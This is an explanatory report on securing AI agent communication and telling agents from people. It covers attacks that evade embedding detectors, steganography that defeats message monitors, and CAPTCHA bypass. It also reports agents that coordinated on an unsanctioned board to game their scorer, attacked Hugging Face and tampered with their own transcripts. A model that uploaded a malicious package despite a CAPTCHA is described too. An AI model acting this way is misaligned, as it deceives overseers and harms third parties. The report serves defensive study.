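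For now, vector messages are mainly a research method. Both sides need access to the models' internals, which commercial APIs generally don't provide, and Fu and colleagues had to train a converter for each pair of models. A shopping agent is therefore unlikely to send vectors to a stranger's agent soon. Vectors are more likely to be used in a closed system, whose operator can decide what to record. *Beyond tokens* reports that developers have settled on using plain language for final answers and vectors for the intermediate steps. People can then read the conclusion but not how the agents reached it.

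### Detectors that look for the odd message out

Some defenses compare agents' messages with one another instead of with human prompts. A text encoder turns each message into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings, and the defense then checks for outliers. Two of these defenses, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, also use information about which agents write to which, and cut off agents whose messages look suspicious.

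These detectors require a sender to look like the rest of the group, though no longer like a human. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, examines what happens when an attacker also looks like the rest of the group.

They start with a short proof. Suppose the detector gives every embedding h a score s(h), and passes messages that score zero or higher. All harmless messages score at least γ, and the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If d is the distance from h to the nearest harmless embedding, then:

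s(h) ≥ γ − L·d

A message therefore passes whenever d is at most γ/L. With γ = 2 and L = 10, any message within 0.2 of a harmless one gets through, whatever request it contains. Zhang and colleagues argue that training can make this safe zone too wide. If the attacks in the training data are easy to tell apart from harmless messages, the detector can separate them without learning a tight boundary around the harmless ones.

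The proof doesn't show that a message inside the zone can do damage. To test that, the researchers had groups of agents discuss a question over several rounds and then vote, while attackers in the group pushed a wrong answer. They compared an obvious attack of the kind used in earlier studies with three subtler ones. In their example, the question is about the main gas in Earth's atmosphere, and the attacker wants the group to choose carbon dioxide over nitrogen.

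- In Slow Drift, the attacker begins by agreeing on nitrogen, then mentions carbon dioxide, and only later suggests that it may be the answer.
- In Benign Wrapper, it gives a correct explanation of why the answer is nitrogen and adds a short instruction to choose carbon dioxide.
- In Chaos Seeding, it encourages the other agents to disagree, so that harmless messages spread out and no longer form a tight group.

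The subtler attacks produced messages closer to normal ones. In the obvious attack, the average distance between attackers' and harmless agents' messages was 0.236, compared with 0.198 between harmless agents who disagreed with each other. With Benign Wrapper, those distances were 0.156 and 0.162, so attackers' messages differed from harmless agents' messages about as much as disagreeing harmless agents' messages differed from each other.

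The table shows the group's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the agents ran Llama 3.1 8B. Without an attack or a defense, the group answered 65.0% of the questions correctly.

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence-based defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Slow Drift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
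| Benign Wrapper | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Chaos Seeding | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

G-Safeguard raised accuracy by 21 percentage points against the obvious attack, but by only 6.8 points against Slow Drift and 4 against Chaos Seeding. Under Benign Wrapper, it lowered accuracy by 9.4 points compared with no defense. GUARDIAN lowered accuracy under all three subtle attacks. A detector can lower accuracy by cutting off harmless agents while leaving the attacker in place.

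Results varied with the model and the task. When the agents ran Qwen3-4B and solved grade-school math problems, G-Safeguard raised average accuracy under the subtle attacks from 80.6% to 89.3%, close to the new defense's 90.5%. Embedding detectors can still help in some groups of agents, but good results against obvious attacks don't show which ones.

Zhang and colleagues propose using the sender's own uncertainty instead. Their defense measures this as entropy, the spread of the model's next-token predictions, and averages the entropy at the most uncertain positions in a message to get a confidence score. The system can then block low-confidence messages, or attach the score and tell the receiving agents to give uncertain messages less weight.

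This signal fades quickly unless the defense acts on it. Without blocking, the confidence score's ability to pick out subtle attackers fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third, where 0.5 is chance, as harmless agents started repeating what the attackers wrote. With blocking from the start, it fell only to 0.75. The embedding score fell from about 0.6 to 0.5. Attacks also spread faster in more connected groups, succeeding 48% of the time when every agent heard from every other, but 16% in a sparse network.

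Confidence scores require token probabilities from the sender's model. An operator who runs all the agents can get them, but a stranger's agent could report false numbers. The attackers in these experiments also tried only to keep their embeddings close to normal, and didn't try to raise their confidence scores. An attacker could write a message in advance and have its model copy it out, which would probably produce high confidence throughout. An honest agent may also lose influence because it is unsure about a hard question.

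All of these experiments used discussions in ordinary language. In a mixed group, an honest agent might look like the outlier if it is the only one that replies in JSON.

### Hidden messages that no detector can find

Steganography hides a message inside another that looks innocent. It places a strict limit on what any classifier or embedding detector can do.

Consider a detector as a rule that flags some set F of messages. Let P(F) be the probability that an ordinary message falls in that set, which is the false-alarm rate, and Q(F) the probability that a message with hidden content does, which is the catch rate. If the two kinds of message have exactly the same distribution, then for every possible F:

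Q(F) = P(F)

If messages with hidden content have the same distribution as ordinary ones, a detector that flags 1% of ordinary messages will also flag 1% of those with hidden content, so an alarm doesn't change the odds that a message contains any. Better training doesn't help, and neither does collecting more messages if whole conversations also have the same distribution.

Language models can hide messages in their text because software usually picks their words partly at random. If a model gives "soon" and "shortly" a 50% chance each as the next word, the sender can use "soon" for a 0 and "shortly" for a 1 instead of picking at random. If the sender first encrypts the hidden message with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, the bits are perfectly random, so each word is exactly as likely as before. A receiver with the key, the same model and the same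 preceding text can recover the hidden message.

The words a language model chooses between are rarely equally likely, but *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) cites methods that still hide information securely in the model's text. The *Systematic Survey* estimates that agents' ordinary messages can carry several hidden bits per token. At 2 bits per token, a 200-token message could hide 400 bits, enough for 50 characters.

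The limit applies only to detectors that see nothing but the messages, not to operators who can inspect the software that picks the words or find the key. Operators can also shrink the hidden channel. If the software always picks the most likely word, no random choice is left to carry a secret. Another model can also paraphrase each message before delivery, which destroys signals in the choice of words. But according to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), paraphrasing doesn't remove information carried by the choice of meaning, and it often makes agents worse at their task.

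Current agents are still some way from hiding messages perfectly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes experiments in which language models with no training in steganography exchanged secret messages through small changes in wording while equally capable overseers monitored them. Larger models did better, as did pairs that shared background knowledge the overseer lacked. But such informal codes generally change how often certain words appear, which a detector with enough examples could detect.

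Perfect hiding requires a secret key and exact control over how the software picks each word. A model that only writes text lacks that control, but a person who runs both agents could build it in. For now, the mathematical limit therefore gives operators reason to worry mostly about dishonest developers. Perfect hiding would leave no trace in the messages, so nobody can rule it out from the messages alone.

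### A message board that no check covered

Agents don't need to hide their messages if nobody is reading them. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what some of them did instead. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and spent six days at OpenAI.

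Roughly 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they used the board to look for ways to fool the program that scored them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments likely to ruin the volunteers' own scores. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

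One of the compressed messages was a request that joined dozens of words in capital letters with underscores, mixing task names and code references with phrases such as "CAN_YOU_SHARE_DETAILS". A person can work out most of it, but a classifier trained on human prompts might have struggled with the style. Even a very good filter would have missed these messages if it checked only the agents' assigned tasks and final answers.

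A check on a different channel, the agents' written reasoning, might have worked. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report as saying that its monitor for this reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. This is the company's estimate of its own tool, but it is plausible because the agents often discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

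### Strict schemas

A schema lists the fields a message may contain and the values each field may take. Ordinary code can reject anything else without guessing whether the sender is human or honest. As with the parsing filters described above, a field that must hold a date cannot contain an instruction.

Schemas also limit hidden messages. A field with four allowed values can carry at most 2 bits. Random identifiers are an exception, because a sender could replace the 122 random bits of a UUID with about 15 encrypted characters and the result would look just as random. The receiver can prevent this by issuing the identifiers itself.

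Fixed schemas are less flexible than free text. Marro and colleagues give the example of Open Banking, whose fixed format is easy for developers to support but covers only banking data. Fu and colleagues consider rigid templates inadequate for open-ended work between agents. Most developers will also want at least one free-text field, which again leaves room for fluent injections. Checking a message against a schema also doesn't establish that the user wanted the request, since an order to send $5,000 to a thief can have every field filled in correctly.

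### Readable logs

An operator can require agents to keep a plain-language record of everything they send. This takes little beyond storage for agents that already write text, but agents that exchange vectors would lose much of the benefit of doing so. If the LatentMAS team had to write out its full reasoning on the science questions, it would use close to the text-based team's 2,420 tokens. A short summary would use fewer, but nothing guarantees that it would match the vectors.

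*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) suggests recording the vectors together with the receiver's next visible action. An auditor can then look for patterns that link the two without reading the vectors. The researchers tested this on simulated markets in which agents secretly coordinated their bids. They induced the collusion through prompts or by altering the agents' internal activity, so it's unclear how well the method would find collusion that arises some other way.

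Logs are also only as reliable as whatever writes them. In the OpenAI case, at least 20% of the agents studied showed interest in altering their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. Some developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found such changes in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. Logging should therefore run in software that the agents can't modify.

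Reviewing the logs is also difficult. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An operator could face the same problem every day.

### Translating vectors into text

A translator that turned vectors into sentences would let people and classifiers read them again. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one for activations, the vectors a model computes internally as it runs. The translator consists of two copies of that model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description carried more information about the activation.

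During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which a transcript would miss. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. The two copies could in principle learn wording that helps them rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods.

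Demand for such tools is growing because written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on translation tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

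Reading messages between agents would be harder still. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained each translator on activations from one model. A cache holds keys and values from every layer rather than the activations their tool reads, and Cache-to-Cache also blends the caches of two models. An operator would probably have to train a new translator for each model or pair of models, then check that it still works when an agent tries to mislead it.

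## CAPTCHAs and tests meant only for agents

Content filters examine what a sender writes, but websites more often test the visitor, usually with a CAPTCHA, a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The T stands for "Turing", after the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human, whereas a program does the judging in a CAPTCHA. According to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), the aim was to make anyone who opened accounts or submitted forms at machine speed spend effort each time.

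Today's systems fall into three groups. Puzzle tests such as hCaptcha ask the visitor to pick out images or move pieces. Browser checks such as Cloudflare's Turnstile run in the background and look for signs that software is controlling the browser, so the visitor sees a checkbox at most. Invisible scoring, as in Google's reCAPTCHA v3, gives each session a score from 0.0 to 1.0 based on signals about the browser and the visitor's behavior. The site decides what to do with the score and by default accepts anything above 0.5. Google's older reCAPTCHA v2 checks the session in the background and shows a grid of images only if the result is unclear.

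Puzzles are no longer the most common kind of CAPTCHA. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) scanned the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one of four CAPTCHA systems on 35,786 of them. reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle, made up 67% of the total, reCAPTCHA v2 25%, Turnstile 5% and hCaptcha 3%. Actual use is higher, because sites tend to put CAPTCHAs on signup and login pages, which the scan didn't cover.

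### How the puzzles lost ground

The first CAPTCHAs, in the early 2000s, showed warped letters that people could read and software couldn't. Neural networks eventually read them better than people did, and site owners switched to photographs, asking visitors to click every square with a bus or a traffic light. In 2024, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich solved every reCAPTCHA v2 image challenge they tried. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes their solver as a standard type of image-recognition model adapted to that one kind of puzzle, so they didn't need a general-purpose agent.

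Some providers then introduced small logic games, but general-purpose models became able to solve those too. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved an animal-selection puzzle every time. On "Bingo", where the visitor swaps two tiles to complete a row, they succeeded 80% to 90% of the time.

People were never perfect at these tests. *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites a 2023 study that compared people's results with those of published attacks. On puzzle types with figures for both, bots were 85% to 100% accurate and people 50% to 85%. The article likens a good CAPTCHA to a bear-proof garbage bin, which has to keep out the cleverest bear and still open for the least capable person. Making the puzzle harder locks out some people before it locks out the best software.

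Attackers can also pay a service to solve the puzzle. Ousat and colleagues tested seven commercial solving services, which charge between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 solutions. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in every trial, and the six that offered Turnstile passed it every time too. Against reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the session instead of an answer, the services succeeded only 23% of the time on average. Judging by the response times, some services are fully automated, while others probably use human workers or real browsers.

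hCaptcha (2026) maintains that CAPTCHAs are still useful because they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down. The prices give this some support. At $2 per 1,000, somebody testing a million stolen passwords would pay $2,000 for the CAPTCHAs, which may be more than the passwords are worth. Somebody opening ten fake accounts would pay two cents.

### What current systems detect

The Proof of Human benchmark of October 2026 tested how well CAPTCHA systems recognize AI agents. It ran three agents and two scripted bots against each system, 20 times apiece. hCaptcha detected 16%, 0% and 6% of the three agents' runs, and Turnstile detected none, although both caught 95% to 100% of the scripted runs. reCAPTCHA v3 detected 95%, 100% and 72% of the agents' runs but none of the runs by a scripted bot that used a disguised browser.

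The samples are so small that a system that detects none of 20 runs could still have a true detection rate as high as about 14%, but the gap between agents and scripts is too wide to be due to chance. Figures such as 16% and 72% aren't possible with exactly 20 runs, so a few runs probably didn't count.

The benchmark's creators also sell a competing detector. An earlier test, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, has the same conflict of interest. Roundtable's founders compared their company's product, Proof of Human, with four rival detectors in 150 bot sessions each. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, with Proof of Human the highest. The founders acknowledge that they didn't measure how often any detector flagged real people. A detector that flagged every visitor would therefore have scored 100%.

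Roundtable attributes the better results of some systems, including reCAPTCHA v3, to behavioral signals such as typing rhythm. *Broken Gates*, which kept the agent and the task the same and changed only the browser, points to another cause. reCAPTCHA v3 rejected agents in a fresh browser and accepted them in one with an established account and a history of ordinary use. The agents acted the same way each time, so their behavior can't explain the difference. The high detection rates in the October benchmark may therefore partly reflect new browsers with no history. reCAPTCHA v3 might also give a low score to an honest person with a new laptop and a high score to an attacker with a well-used browser.

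Site owners don't always want a high detection rate. The benchmarks count every detected agent as a success, even one shopping for a customer. Turnstile's 0% detection rate could be the best result in the October benchmark for a store that welcomes such agents, if something else stops the harmful ones.

Some agents refuse to attempt CAPTCHAs. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, Perplexity's Comet browser declined every trial, citing concerns about bypassing login protections. Roundtable also found that many agents refused, though most could easily solve hCaptcha's puzzles when they tried. A puzzle that most agents can solve will mainly stop those whose developers trained them to respect it, which are probably the agents a site has least reason to fear.

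### Puzzles designed to stop agents

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed 27 new kinds of puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for agents. They argue that agents beat older puzzles because they can split them into short, checkable steps. In the Bingo puzzle, for example, an agent takes a screenshot, writes out the grid as text, searches for a swap that completes a row and clicks two tiles.

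The new puzzles are harder to divide up in this way. Some reveal the answer only through movement, so no single screenshot contains it. Others ask the visitor to count holes, fold a box mentally, interpret a reflection or drag jigsaw pieces into place. Software generates both the puzzles and their answers for 25 of the 27 kinds, so a site could show every visitor a new puzzle.

To select the puzzles, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash 20 samples of each candidate kind and kept the kinds where it solved fewer than 30% and people solved more than 90%. The final benchmark has 519 puzzles, with a subset of five of each kind that is cheaper to run. The models controlled a real browser through Browser Use, open-source software that lets a language model click, type and drag.

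| Solver | Puzzles solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9% | $3,122 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.2% | $6.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0% | $224 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% | $50 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 1.3% | $27 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.9% | $28 |

The selection method guaranteed a low score only for Gemini 3 Flash, but the other models also scored in the single digits. GPT-5.2's score for each kind of puzzle is a multiple of 20%, which suggests it attempted only the subset of 135. If so, it solved eight puzzles at about $23 per attempt, or $390 per success. People took 31 seconds on average, but the human study was small. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can be harder on people with disabilities, and puzzles that depend on motion, shadows and reflections would be impossible for a blind visitor.

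Even a low success rate can be a problem if visitors are allowed to retry. An agent with a 5.9% chance of passing each attempt would have about a 46% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A site would need to limit retries or rely on each attempt staying expensive.

It's unclear how long the gap will last, because many failures had little to do with understanding the puzzle. In one jigsaw, the agent looked at the right part of the page but clicked "Submit" without dragging a piece. Giving Gemini 3 Flash more time to reason raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0% and 4.4% on the subset, depending on the software around it. Better training in how to operate a browser might remove some of these failures fairly quickly.

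Chen and colleagues built a generator for seven kinds of CAPTCHA, used it to produce about 160,000 worked solutions and corrected mistakes, and trained open models on them. On 1,000 new puzzles from the same generator, one model's success rate rose from 39.3% to 84.2%. GPT-5.4, without this training, solved 56.8%. On 26 kinds of real-world CAPTCHA, the same open model gained only about 11 percentage points on average and still failed almost completely on some kinds.

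This weakens one of the main arguments for the new puzzles. Liu and colleagues value unlimited generation because it prevents attackers from memorizing answers. But an attacker who obtains the generator, or builds a similar one, also gets unlimited practice puzzles with answers.

### Newer models on other puzzles

The models in the table date from 2025, and their successors have done much better on other tests. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of simulated CAPTCHA, including sliders, jigsaws and clicking icons in order. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%, while the weakest model, Qwen-Max, solved 9.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 55.5% of the icon sequences. The puzzles differ from those in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, so the scores don't show how these models would do on that test.

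Scores fell when Song and colleagues surrounded the puzzle with a cluttered web page, and fell further when the test also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with its answer. At least for these models, a CAPTCHA is harder to pass if it also checks how the puzzle was solved.

By September 2026, 爱范儿 had reported that GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. Its varied and fairly difficult tasks include finding Waldo, drawing a perfect circle and parking a car, but the game doesn't check the player's browser or account history.

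That same month, Anthropic described how a very capable model got stuck on an ordinary CAPTCHA. *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its model Mythos 5 and had left internet access open by mistake. The model decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public index of Python software, and first had to register an account there. It wrote the malicious code easily, but the registration page used hCaptcha, and the model's attempts to get past it filled hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript.

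*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a model trying to solve a puzzle in which it had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly, doubting each conclusion, until the puzzle expired. The model eventually uploaded the package, so the CAPTCHA delayed the attack but didn't prevent it. A delay can be useful if someone is watching, but nobody noticed this one in time.

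A model can have the skills to solve a puzzle and still be too slow or too unsure to finish before the time limit. Site owners can't count on such failures, because a model that fails today may pass after its next update, and the owners would see only another successful visitor.

### What a perfect CAPTCHA would get wrong

Suppose a store installs a CAPTCHA that every person passes and every program fails. Of the store's 100,000 sessions, 94,000 come from honest people, 5,000 from honest people's agents, 800 from harmful bots, and 200 from people committing fraud by hand.

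The CAPTCHA correctly identifies every visitor as human or automated and blocks all 5,800 automated sessions. But 86% of those sessions are harmless, and all 200 human fraudsters get in. A more accurate CAPTCHA can't fix this, because the store needs to know whether a visitor means harm, and the test only shows whether the visitor is a person.

The harmful bots might not stay out for long, either, because their owners could hire people to solve the puzzles, as some solving services probably do already. The price of a solution would then depend on wages and how long a person takes, however hard the puzzle is for an AI. At 31 seconds each, a worker could solve about 116 of the new puzzles an hour. If the worker earned $3 an hour, each solution would cost about 2.6 cents. That is several times the current price, so it would deter some bulk attacks, but it is far below the $23 that GPT-5.2 seems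 to have cost per attempt.

An honest agent could also get help by pausing to ask its user to solve the puzzle. This is reasonable for a single large purchase but works badly for an agent that compares prices on 30 sites overnight. Whether the user or a hired solver completes the puzzle, the store learns only that a person was available when it appeared. It doesn't learn whether that person knows what the agent is about to do or has any right to use the account.

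TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) reports that Cloudflare is developing a protocol with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify to manage bot traffic without CAPTCHAs.

### Puzzles that keep people out

Some developers have reversed the test so that only agents pass. *Prove You Are a Robot*, by Secilmis, describes how the company behind Browser Use tried this for signups. Software picked a type of math problem and a language at random, wrote the numbers in that language, then scrambled the text with random capitals, symbols and spaces. The agent had to answer before the challenge expired.

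The published example writes its numbers in Toki Pona, an invented language in which "luka" means five. Two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at a combined speed of 118 miles per hour. A bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles per hour until they meet. The trains meet after 100/118 hours, so the bird flies 116 × 100/118, or about 98.3 miles. A language model can read the scrambled text directly. Most people would give up and use the ordinary signup page, which stayed open to them, so the test mattered little. The company had retired it by August 2026 and now advises creating an API key and giving it to the agent.

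Other reverse CAPTCHAs require the visitor to compute a hash, list prime numbers or decode some text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *aCAPTCHA* that a ten-line script can pass such tests, so passing proves only that the visitor is automated. They set out to build a test that excludes scripts as well as people.

They describe each sender by three capabilities, written ⟨x, r, s⟩. Here x is the ability to take actions, such as sending web requests, r is general reasoning, and s is memory from one round to the next. Each has the value 1 if the sender can use it within a time limit τ, and 0 otherwise. This gives three classes:

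- An agent has all three capabilities within the limit, or ⟨1, 1, 1⟩.
- A script has some but not all of them. An ordinary program can act and remember but not reason, which makes it ⟨1, 0, 1⟩.
- A human has all three in principle but is too slow to use any of them in time, and so counts as ⟨0, 0, 0⟩.

The test takes the form of a security game. The verifier picks a new challenge and sets the time limit, and accepts the sender only if it answers correctly in time. The test is secure to level ε if, for every sender A that lacks at least one capability:

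Pr[A passes] ≤ ε

Xu and colleagues prove that aCAPTCHA meets this condition, but the proof assumes that senders lacking at least one of the three capabilities have at most an ε chance of solving the challenges in time. The theorem is little more than a restatement of that assumption, so whether the test works in practice depends on the challenges.

Each session has three rounds. In each one, the sender receives a dense technical report, averaging 682 tokens, and has 15 seconds to answer a question about it. The reports scatter the relevant facts across several paragraphs and include plausible conclusions that later turn out to be wrong. Later rounds refer back indirectly, with phrases such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", so the sender has to remember its earlier answers.

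To estimate how long a person would need, the researchers add up the time to read the report, react and type an answer. With L tokens to read and A tokens to type, the estimate is:

T = L/5 + 0.35 + A/0.9 seconds

For an average report and a ten-token answer, the estimated human time is about 148 seconds, almost ten times the 15-second limit. Xu and colleagues call this a strict lower bound, but it uses average reading speed and assumes that people read every word. Someone who skims for the answer would be faster, though probably not fast enough to finish regularly within the limit. No people took the test, and the human times in the evaluation were simulated.

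The researchers did test one real agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, in 20 sessions. Its median time was 7.1 seconds per round, and it stayed within the limit in 18 sessions. They conclude that the agent completes the test reliably, but their numbers don't support this. Twenty full sessions would have produced 60 rounds, but the server recorded 47 because some sessions ended early after wrong answers. A session that ends early loses at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions never reached the third. The agent therefore passed at most 13 of 20 sessions (65%), which is probably too low a rate for a website to keep using the test.

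The prototype's 540 possible sessions also combined only 20 sets of reports and 180 questions, so a script that had stored the answers could pass without reasoning. Xu and colleagues recognize this risk and recommend replacing the reports regularly.

### When a person asks a chatbot

Neither test works well against a person who copies the puzzle into a chatbot. With Browser Use's puzzle, the person only has to paste in the scrambled text and copy back the answer before the challenge expires.

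aCAPTCHA's time limit makes it harder. Xu and colleagues argue that any human step would take the total beyond the limit, but they didn't test this. Suppose a practiced user has a chatbot open with instructions already in place. If pasting the report takes four seconds, the chatbot's answer five and copying it back three, the round takes 12 seconds, which is within the limit. The chatbot also keeps the earlier rounds in the same conversation, so it can handle the references to them.

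A small program that relays the messages would be more dependable. Xu and colleagues anticipate this and count any combination that meets the deadline as an agent, even a person using outside tools. This keeps the definition consistent, but "agent" then means only that somebody on the other end of the connection can use a fast language model, which almost anyone can do. After passing the test, the person can stop using the model and type the remaining messages by hand.

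Passing the test therefore shows that the sender had access to a capability at one moment. It doesn't identify the sender or the user, or show that the user authorized a particular request. It also doesn't establish intent, since an attacker's agent will pass as easily as an honest one. Xu and colleagues present aCAPTCHA as one layer to combine with identity checks, and state that it can't exclude an agent with hostile aims.

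The reverse CAPTCHA is proposed mainly for places meant only for agents, such as Moltbook, a social network where agents post and vote. A person posing as an agent there could spread false information or disrupt work that agents hand to one another. But a hostile agent could pass the test and do the same damage faster. The reverse CAPTCHA repeats the original CAPTCHA's mistake of screening visitors by whether they are human instead of by what they are likely to do.

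Browser Use now recommends an API key, which ties each request to an account that the company can charge, limit or close. A key doesn't show whether the sender can reason, but the link to an account is more useful to a business deciding whether to serve the next request.

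## Behavioral anomaly detection on web pages and accounts

A behavioral detector can monitor a whole visit, whereas a CAPTCHA tests the visitor at one moment. The detector is trained on records of people using websites and flags sessions that differ too much from them. This approach assumes that honest visitors will behave much as people have in the past. AI agents often behave differently, even when they are doing exactly what their users asked.

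Websites rely on behavioral signals partly because few agents identify themselves. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions from July to September 2026 had no verified identity. The figure comes from Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection.

### How a detector learns what is normal

A detector first turns each session into a set of numbers, called features, such as the average length of a click. For each feature, it calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ across human sessions. It can then measure how unusual a new value x is:

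z = (x − μ) / σ

In the data behind *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), people held the mouse button down for an average of about 110 milliseconds per click, with a standard deviation of 30. A 2-millisecond click is 3.6 standard deviations below that average. If human click durations follow a bell curve, only about one in 6,000 is that short.

A detector that flags anything more than two standard deviations from the mean will flag about 4.6% of people on a single feature. With ten independent features, it will flag about 37% of people on at least one. Practical detectors therefore usually combine the features into one score.

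Some detectors are trained only on human sessions and flag any session that looks unfamiliar. Others are trained on both human and bot sessions and classify a new session by which group it resembles more. This second kind has to put an AI agent in one of the two groups, even if the agent resembles neither.

### Why agents stand out on a page

In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters write that a person's mouse tends to move in arcs because the wrist pivots, and it shakes slightly because hands tremble. People also take a moment to click a checkbox after seeing it. Scripts often move the pointer in straight lines or perfect curves.

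Many agents click without moving the mouse pointer across the page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven agents on a test website and found that the pointer jumped straight to each click. The software that controls the browser can click at a chosen position without passing through the points in between.

Typing differs just as much between people and agents. A person who types 60 words a minute enters about five characters a second. Browser Use waited 5.3 milliseconds between keys and held each one for 10.2 milliseconds, or about 65 characters a second. OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT agents and Perplexity's Comet pasted their text instead. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome normally filled a field in one step, without pressing any keys.

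People also scroll smoothly, while all seven agents moved down the page in jumps. Some went directly to the element they wanted, probably because they could read the page's code. Others moved in short bursts, which suggests they were looking at one screenshot after another.

These page signals come from how software operates the browser, so an agent can trigger them whether it runs in a data center or on its user's laptop. Account signals depend more on where the agent runs.

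### Why cloud agents stand out in account records

Account signals compare a login with the account's history. A login-hours check flags activity at times when the owner is usually offline. A device check looks for a browser, screen size or time zone that the account hasn't used before. The "impossible travel" rule described earlier compares the distance between two logins with the time between them.

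Suppose a woman in Denver opens her airline's app at 9:00 and then asks a cloud agent to change her seat. The agent logs in at 9:05 from a data center in Virginia, about 2,400 km away, which implies a travel speed of 28,800 km/h, roughly 30 times that of an airliner. If she also asks the agent to watch for cheaper fares overnight, it may log in at 3 a.m.

The agent's device will also look suspicious. In the *FP-Agent* tests, Manus, a cloud agent owned by Meta, ran almost entirely on Linux machines with the clock set to UTC and no fonts installed. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported Linux and sometimes a Mac, but it pasted with Ctrl+V even when it reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. An airline might also see the same unusual machine log in to hundreds of customers' accounts, as it would if a thief were trying stolen passwords.

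Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general problem that the server sees an intermediary instead of the user. A site could let the owner approve the agent and add its device to the account's baseline. But an attacker with the owner's password could then use the same agent service and match the new baseline.

Operators can also hide some of these signals. Lagonsin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic*, describes findings by Cequence, which sells bot protection. Meta's personal agent, Muse, used a real Chrome browser in the cloud but connected through a consumer VPN, a service that replaces the user's network address with one of its own. At financial institutions, it also completed multi-factor checks, which ask for something besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone.

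An agent that runs on the user's own computer has the user's usual address and device, so it doesn't need to disguise either. *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working* (Worley, 2026) reports that Google's browsing agent works inside Chrome and reached paying US subscribers in January 2026. Account checks probably work best against cloud agents whose operators haven't tried to make them look like ordinary users.

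### Detectors with only two labels

In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, studied detectors that must label every visitor as either human or bot. Their human data came from more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs. They generated 5,000 synthetic bot samples, some with no mouse activity, some with crude movements and some designed to resemble people.

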